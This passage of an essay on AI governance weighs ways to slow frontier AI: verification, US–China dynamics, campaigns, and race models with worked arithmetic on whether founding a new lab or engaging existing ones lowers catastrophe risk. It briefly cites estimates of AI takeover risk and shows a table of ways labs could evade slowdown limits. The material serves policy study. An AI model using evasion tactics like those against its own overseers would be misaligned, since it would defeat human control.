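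### Verification and what to measure

A lab that slows down wants proof that its rivals have done the same. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key step towards this proof, because people who work inside a company can see what it is training. But assessors who study only a few models the company has selected, as at OpenAI, would probably not notice a large training run elsewhere in the company.

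Governments checking each other's compliance with a slowdown would need something they could count, such as chips. A one-gigawatt computing site is too big to hide easily, and inspectors could compare the chips a country has bought with the chips they find. It would be harder for them to tell what the chips were being used for, and hardware inspections would not detect advances that came from better research ideas.

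The parties would also have to agree on what "slower" means. They could limit several things, but a lab could find a way around each of them.

| What the agreement limits | How outsiders could check | How a lab could still speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in a training run | Count chips and inspect records of their use | Find more efficient methods, or split the work into smaller runs |
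| Dangerous capabilities | Have independent testers try each model | Improve abilities that the tests don't cover |
| The rate of improvement | Compare successive models on the same tasks | Exploit the large uncertainty in the estimates |
| Moving to the next stage of training without approval | Place evaluators in each lab with the power to refuse | Press for lenient evaluators or weak standards |

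METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it would be to limit the rate of improvement, because even evaluators inside the company could only place it roughly between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. If an agreement had capped it at 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic could have been within the cap or far beyond it. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked for shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself, but the company would also need to say at what reading it should stop.

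Computing power is the easiest of these to check, and an evaluator's approval is the hardest to get around by technical means. An agreement could cap the computing power used in training runs, which governments can verify, and require an evaluator's approval for runs below the cap. Approval would matter most when new methods let labs do more with the same chips.

### The Chinese labs

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China. If they slow down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley used the same concern to argue against slowing down at all.

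This limit creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. If the lead is six months, an agreement among American labs can gain them at most six months in total. Amodei hoped for a year or two, so his second step can't provide enough time unless the lead is much longer than six months or his third step, an agreement with China, succeeds.

His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Stricter chip controls could protect that lead and allow more time for safety work. But they could also make an agreement harder to reach, since China's government has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep its companies permanently in second place.

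A government might still slow down out of self-interest. If its leaders believed that nobody could control a more advanced system, they would have no reason to want one, even if a rival was trying to build it. So the prospects for an agreement depend a lot on whether officials in both countries think they themselves could lose control of AI. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared the second thoughts that American lab leaders had expressed.

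### When the US government stopped a lab

On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that the government should have the power to block dangerous AI. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and later government requests as a licensing system in practice.

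The case shows that a government can use existing laws to make a lab stop offering a model within days, whatever the lab's leaders think. The administration's preference for self-policing in September was therefore a choice, and it could choose differently after a worse incident.

But the order applied only to Anthropic while its competitors carried on, so it was not a joint slowdown, and Anthropic could still train new models. Export controls are also meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and they are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. Officials with such broad powers could use them against a company they dislike. A law with published thresholds for all developers would make that harder and let the labs plan ahead.

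### Campaigning from outside

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. Grace described a double standard in which people spent a decade and a half on designing a perfectly good AI that could take over the world, then called it unrealistic to ask others not to build a dangerous one. This is close to what happened at MIRI, which tried to build Friendly AI long before it campaigned for a halt.

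Grace points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic engineering, where researchers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments in the 1970s. Human genetic modification is especially relevant, because many countries have avoided it without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

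Funders can also slow AI by moving money to safer research, journals by delaying the publication of details, chipmakers by restricting sales, and researchers by refusing certain work until they know it is safe. Grace thinks that people exaggerate the difficulty of slowing AI by imagining either terrorism or a perfect global treaty. Even a partial or temporary delay could be useful.

One of Grace's examples shows that restraint is possible, but also that it can last too long and lead to deaths. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI also attracts far more money than cloning did, and its risks are more disputed. Grace was tentative, and said only that the first guess about slowing AI should be a strong "probably".

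One objection she lists is that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous system arrives, so the best plan is to get as close as possible and then stop. Amodei's case for pacing in 2026 rather than 2023 is partly a version of this. The plan requires people to recognise the last safe moment and have an agreement ready by then. Negotiating one takes time, so talks have to begin while the models still look harmless.

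MIRI now works mainly on this kind of preparation. Its 2024 strategy put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, aiming to get major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The same year, MIRI's technical governance team drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI.

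MIRI wants a halt with no fixed end, while Amodei wants to keep building, but more slowly. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. But a small non-profit is much better suited to working towards such an agreement than to building AGI, because the work requires writers, lawyers and technical experts more than chips. MIRI now relies on persuasion, which brings it closer to Taylor's side of the old argument, though it mostly tries to persuade governments and the public rather than people at DeepMind.

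Newer campaigns have a similar aim. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Team Human can use the usual campaign methods, such as asking voters to pressure their representatives, without any lab's cooperation.

### Public pressure and private access

Some people in AI safety worry that campaigning against the labs will lose them friends there. Grace, who takes this objection from Scott Alexander, accepts that labs might retaliate but denies that asking for slower progress betrays anyone. She argues that people at the labs are pursuing the outcome they prefer, and that their critics are entitled to do the same.

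The events of September suggest that outside pressure can help people inside the labs. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and a forced pause had become a real political proposal. An employee who wanted her company to accept evaluators or support legislation could tell her boss that the alternative might be worse. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had announced that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and was willing to work with other labs, with or without government support.

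But the same pressure produced the accord, which every company could sign without agreeing to slow down. A lab facing criticism may look for the easiest way to end it. Campaigners can make that harder by asking for a specific rule, such as a ceiling on training runs that inspectors can check, and by continuing to ask for it after the lab offers something weaker.

Independence also makes campaigners more believable. When Amodei asks for regulation, Sacks can accuse him of trying to protect Anthropic from competition. That accusation is much weaker against a non-profit that owns no shares in a lab and gets no money from one. People in the labs who support regulation may therefore need allies who don't depend on the labs.

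The risk of losing private access is greatest for organisations that test models, because a lab can end that access or decline to renew it. METR publicly criticised Anthropic and continued to work with it, so a lab doesn't necessarily punish criticism of its evidence. A campaign to shut down its main business would be much harder for a lab to tolerate. It makes sense for separate organisations to evaluate and to campaign, with evaluators publishing their findings and campaigners using them to argue for a law.

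## Estimating which choice lowers the risk

An alignment organisation choosing between evaluating labs and founding one can write down its guesses about the risk under each choice. The resulting risk estimates won't be reliable, but the exercise shows which guesses affect them most. The hardest guess is how existing labs would react to a newcomer, and mathematical models of AI races can help with it.

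### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Much of this research builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Carl Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. The model uses these symbols:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
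- **µ** measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team can gain little by cutting corners.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds another team succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Δ** is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

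Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors then worked out the Nash equilibrium.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If this leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level more than Δ lower, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The second team will therefore undercut the leader whenever se is greater than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e and still win.

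For example, with full hostility (e = 1) and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a new team enters 0.2 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With half the hostility, the same new team would raise the risk from zero to 60%. A new team 0.7 behind the leader would not change the risk, because the existing second team would still be the closest rival. So in this version of the model, a new team raises the risk by getting close to the leader.

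The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. With µ = 1, its formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

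More hostility never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

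### Newcomers that refuse to cut corners

All the teams in this model have the same preferences, including how much they care about safety. An alignment organisation would enter the race because it expected to care more about safety than its rivals, so the model would have to be extended to cover it.

Suppose again that the leader is 0.6 ahead under full hostility. A newcomer enters 0.2 behind it and promises never to go below safety 0.9. If everyone believes the promise, the leader only has to stay ahead of its old rival, so it keeps its safety at 0.6 and the risk stays at 40%. If the leader doesn't believe the promise, it prepares for the newcomer to drop its precautions, and the risk rises to 80%.

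A careful newcomer can avoid doing harm if its rivals believe it will stay careful even if it falls behind. But it will then lose the race. To win with safety 0.9 against fully hostile rivals, it would need a lead of 0.9, which amounts to MIRI's old requirement for a long lead.

Later models cover cautious competitors in more detail. Like the older paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms make the race riskier, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

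However, these economists also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, explains that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully. A government project designed to put safety first could also slow them down. This is the most encouraging result for a safety-minded entrant, but a start-up would find it harder to make a convincing commitment because, unlike a government project, it has to repay investors.

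Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what one careful lab can achieve. Gan models three labs that each put half their computing power into capabilities research, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If one lab almost stops its capabilities research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same restraint would cut the risk to 6%, so the lone lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

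Gan's careful lab is one of the original three, so the result applies to convincing an existing lab to slow down, not to founding a new one. In the same model, a race between only two labs carries a 53% risk, slightly less than two racing labs plus a very careful third. This comparison is weak evidence because it depends on how Gan divides the danger among the labs, but it gives no reason to think that adding a careful lab to a two-lab race would help.

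Rivals may speed up when one lab holds back. In Gan's model, they respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what a lab would be worth anyway. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times that worth, and with four labs, more than eight times. So each lab that joins the race makes it harder for one lab's restraint to slow the others.

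### Knowledge of rivals and of the danger

The finding that races become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities has not held up as a general rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that, in an earlier version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), this knowledge reduced the risk except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory. The later version finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

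*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden progress makes it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's conclusion. In the newer model, the firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and respond to what the other does. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint or respond to a broken promise. Labs make decisions all the time, so the newer result is more relevant to them, and it supports placing evaluators inside labs.

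Models also differ on whether greater danger slows a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and that only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. But in the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger does not affect any competitor's decision, because a catastrophe hits everyone, whoever causes it.

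A lab's willingness to pause seems to depend on whether it thinks its own pause would make a catastrophe less likely. An organisation trying to persuade a lab's leaders should therefore find out whether they believe this before spending months proving that AI is dangerous.

### Safety methods that rivals copy

A newcomer could lose the race and still help if other labs copied its safety methods. In *Who's Driving?* (2025), Fudenberg and Koh find that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, which can make cooperating more worthwhile than going alone. They also find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, though developers may still race.

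But better safety methods may lead labs to go faster. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. They speed up instead, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the benefit.

A new monitoring tool might make a dangerous model seem safe enough for a lab to release when it would otherwise have kept it back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation, and in their model of competing states it can outweigh the benefit of the safety improvement. Risk compensation is less likely if the competitors are so hostile that they would have used the dangerous version anyway.

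Labs copying each other may have another drawback. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to rush to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. A newcomer might not speed everyone up, because firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. But OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT before Anthropic's chatbot, which is a reason not to count on firms holding back.

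On balance, safety methods still seem worth spreading under the models, but an organisation should expect less benefit than if the labs did not speed up.

### A break-even sum for a new lab

The following calculations use made-up numbers to show how the risk depends on several quantities. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r if the organisation doesn't build a lab. If it does, the new lab has a probability p of leading when AI becomes dangerous, and in that case the risk is s. Otherwise an existing lab leads, and the risk is r + a, where a is the change the new lab has caused in its rivals' risk.

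The total risk with the new lab is ps + (1 − p)(r + a). Entering the race therefore helps only if:

p(r − s) > (1 − p)a

The left side is the benefit of the new lab leading in place of a more dangerous one. The right side is the harm the new lab does by making its rivals more dangerous and then losing to them. If the new lab is safer than its rivals but makes them more dangerous, it lowers the risk only when p is greater than a/(r − s + a).

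Suppose r is 20%, s is 10% and a is 2 percentage points. The new lab then lowers the total risk only if its chance of leading is more than one in six. If its chance is only 5%, the total risk rises from 20% to 21.4%, even though s is half of r. But if the new lab's example makes its rivals safer, so that a is −1 point instead of 2, the total falls to 18.55% at the same 5% chance.

The effect on rivals, *a*, is hard to predict because some factors raise it and others lower it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, argues that racing leads opponents to race too and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Both effects raise *a*, while good practices that rivals copy lower it. Anthropic's "race to the top" theory is in effect a claim that *a* is negative for a successful, careful lab. If so, founding such a lab helps even if it never leads the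 field.

The table changes the inputs while keeping the risk without a new lab at 20%.

| Case | Chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Change in rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 10% | +2 points | 21.4% |
| The newcomer is far more competitive | 20% | 10% | +2 points | 19.6% |
| The newcomer is almost perfectly safe | 5% | 1% | +2 points | 20.95% |
| The newcomer barely affects the race | 5% | 10% | +0.5 points | 19.98% |
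| Rivals copy its methods | 5% | 10% | −1 point | 18.55% |
| Rivals copy its methods but speed up | 5% | 10% | −0.7 points | 18.84% |

Making the new lab almost perfectly safe isn't enough to justify the plan, because the lab probably won't lead. If it has a 5% chance of leading, a one-point change in rivals' risk matters 19 times as much as a one-point change in its own. Whether starting the lab lowers the overall risk therefore depends almost entirely on how it affects other labs, even though founders tend to think hard about how safe their own would be.

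By contrast, if a strong competitor has a one-in-three chance of leading and is 10 points safer than its rivals, it can raise their risk by up to 5 points before it does more harm than good. Someone could therefore think that Anthropic has reduced the risk and still oppose founding another lab with much weaker prospects.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover in scenarios that depend on how much governments and companies are willing to do. His estimates run from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no effort on safety. A table posted by Charbel Raphael lists 20% for a company that uses a lead of a few months to work on safety, and 45% if only a small team inside the company makes an effort.

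If the newcomer would be like the careful company and its rivals like the other one, r is 45% and s is 20%. If a stays at 2 points, the newcomer needs only about a 7% chance of leading. But acceleration might do more harm when the labs are already more dangerous. If it raises their risk by a tenth, as in the starting example, a is 4.5 points and the newcomer needs about a 15% chance. So someone more worried about AI in general isn't necessarily more justified in founding a lab.

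### The same sum for engaging

Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of persuading a lab to make a change that would cut the risk by 10 percentage points if that lab leads. The lab has a one-in-three chance of leading. Engaging with the lab would then cut the risk by about 0.33 percentage points on average (10% × 10 × 1/3), less any harm from helping it make AI more capable.

This alone lowers the risk less than a new lab with a 5% chance of leading, which would lower it by 0.5 points if it had no effect on its rivals. But the new lab loses its advantage if it raises rivals' risk by more than about 0.18 points. That is very little acceleration for a company that has to recruit researchers from other labs, raise billions and convince investors that it can win.

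Engagement also has a narrow margin. If the organisation's research helps the lab build better products and this adds 0.1 points to the overall risk, about 0.23 points of benefit remain. If it adds 0.5 points, the organisation has increased the risk on balance. Many private meetings will add almost nothing to a lab's capabilities, but training methods that customers would pay for could easily add more.

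Helping a careful lab can also affect its rivals. Jensen and his co-authors modelled the effect of giving one developer cheaper computing power. When that developer is only somewhat more careful than its competitors, the help often makes the outcome less safe, partly because competitors may take less care in order to keep up and the careful developer can't fully make up for it. Help improves safety more reliably if the developer is much more careful than its competitors, or if the help is so generous that nobody else can compete. The model doesn't allow new developers to enter, but its results still give donors, investors and engineers reason to be cautious about backing a lab because it is slightly more careful than the rest.

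The benefit of engagement also depends on what the lab is asked to do. If the lab has to slow down so much that its chance of leading falls from one in three to one in six, and an unchanged rival takes its place, the benefit falls by half, to about 0.17 points. If the change burdens labs so little that they all copy it, the benefit triples to 1 point. If a small safety team could persuade its company to behave like Greenblatt's careful company, the cut in risk would be 25 points instead of 10, and the benefit would be about 0.83 points.

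The 10% chance of success needs more justification than any other input. The pauses of 2026 show that labs can change course, but most of them followed incidents, so an outside organisation can't assume that its arguments would have the same effect. If the chance of success is 2%, the same engagement is worth less than 0.07 points.

A campaign for a rule that binds every lab can be valued in the same way. The rule would apply to whichever lab led, so a 3.3% chance of cutting the risk by 10 points everywhere is worth as much as a 10% chance of the same cut at one lab.

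### Costs, reversibility and other organisations

These calculations compare one attempt at engaging with one attempt at competing, but they leave out the cost of each. Founding a lab like SSI takes billions of dollars, while a few people can hold meetings with developers or test their models for a tiny fraction of that. An organisation with $10 million can afford several attempts at engagement, but not a lab with a realistic chance of leading the race.

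Money invested in a new lab is not necessarily lost to other safety work, since most of SSI's investors would probably not have donated their money to evaluators instead. Skilled people are scarcer than money. If a new lab hires 20 good alignment researchers, their previous employers lose them, and an estimate of the lab's effect on risk should account for the work they would have done there.

Stopping engagement is also much easier than closing a lab. An evaluator can end a contract and publish its reasons, whereas a founder who decides that the new lab was a mistake has investors and staff who want to continue, and rivals will already have reacted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that in standard investment theory, waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly. Racing weakens this reason to wait, since an organisation that waits may lose its chance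 to enter. But if the two choices look about equally good, the one that is easier to undo is better.

Several organisations may be making the same calculation at once. Suppose five groups each consider founding a lab that would have a 5% chance of leading and would add half a point to rivals' risk. Each group calculates that founding its lab would slightly reduce the total risk. But if all five enter and compete for the same careful researchers, their combined chance of leading might be only 10%, while together they would add 2.5 points to rivals' risk, raising the total risk to 21.25%.

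They can also go wrong if only one of them acts. Suppose founding another lab would be harmful, and each of the five groups has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 67%. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A group that favours entry when others with similar values and information have decided against it should suspect that it has made the error.

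Engagement suffers less from this problem because one overconfident evaluator doesn't start a new race. But organisations can still count the same benefit more than once. If three groups press a lab for the same change, they can't each claim a separate 10% chance of success.

### Founders who overrate their own safety

The people who estimate how safe a new lab would be are usually the people who want to run it. Suppose they think it would have a 20% chance of leading and a 10% risk if it led. With *a* still at 2 percentage points, they would calculate that founding the lab reduces the total risk from 20% to 19.6%. But if the true chance of leading is 5% and the true risk is 18%, founding it raises the total to 21.8%. If the lab would be no safer than its rivals and still speeds them up, it raises the total risk at any chance of leading below 100%.

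Sincere founders can still get this wrong, because they may underestimate how difficult safety is. Jensen and his co-authors model a developer who believes that safety is easier to achieve than it is. If this mistake is large enough, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the competitor is better than competing with it. So a founder's confidence in a particular solution to alignment should sometimes count against funding the lab, especially if nobody outside the lab has checked the solution.

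The estimates of p and s also depend on each other. A lab that takes every precaution will move more slowly, so founders can't combine the safety of their most careful plan with the speed of their most ambitious one. They should ask how safe the lab would be in the futures where it leads, since in many of those it will have skipped precautions to get ahead.

Careful people may take more risks once they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain them. A simple game is weak evidence about how a company would behave, but a new lab starts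 behind its rivals, and its founders can't rely on cautious hires to keep its development safe.

At least one potential backer has acted on these doubts. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they didn't want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough. This is only one person's judgement, but they gave up a chance to make a great deal of money by acting on it.

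Founders could correct for some of this by asking people who won't work for the lab or own shares in it to estimate its chance of leading, its risk and its effect on rivals. Those people should see the technical plan and be free to publish their estimates. If the case for the lab holds only with the founders' own estimates, they should not start it.
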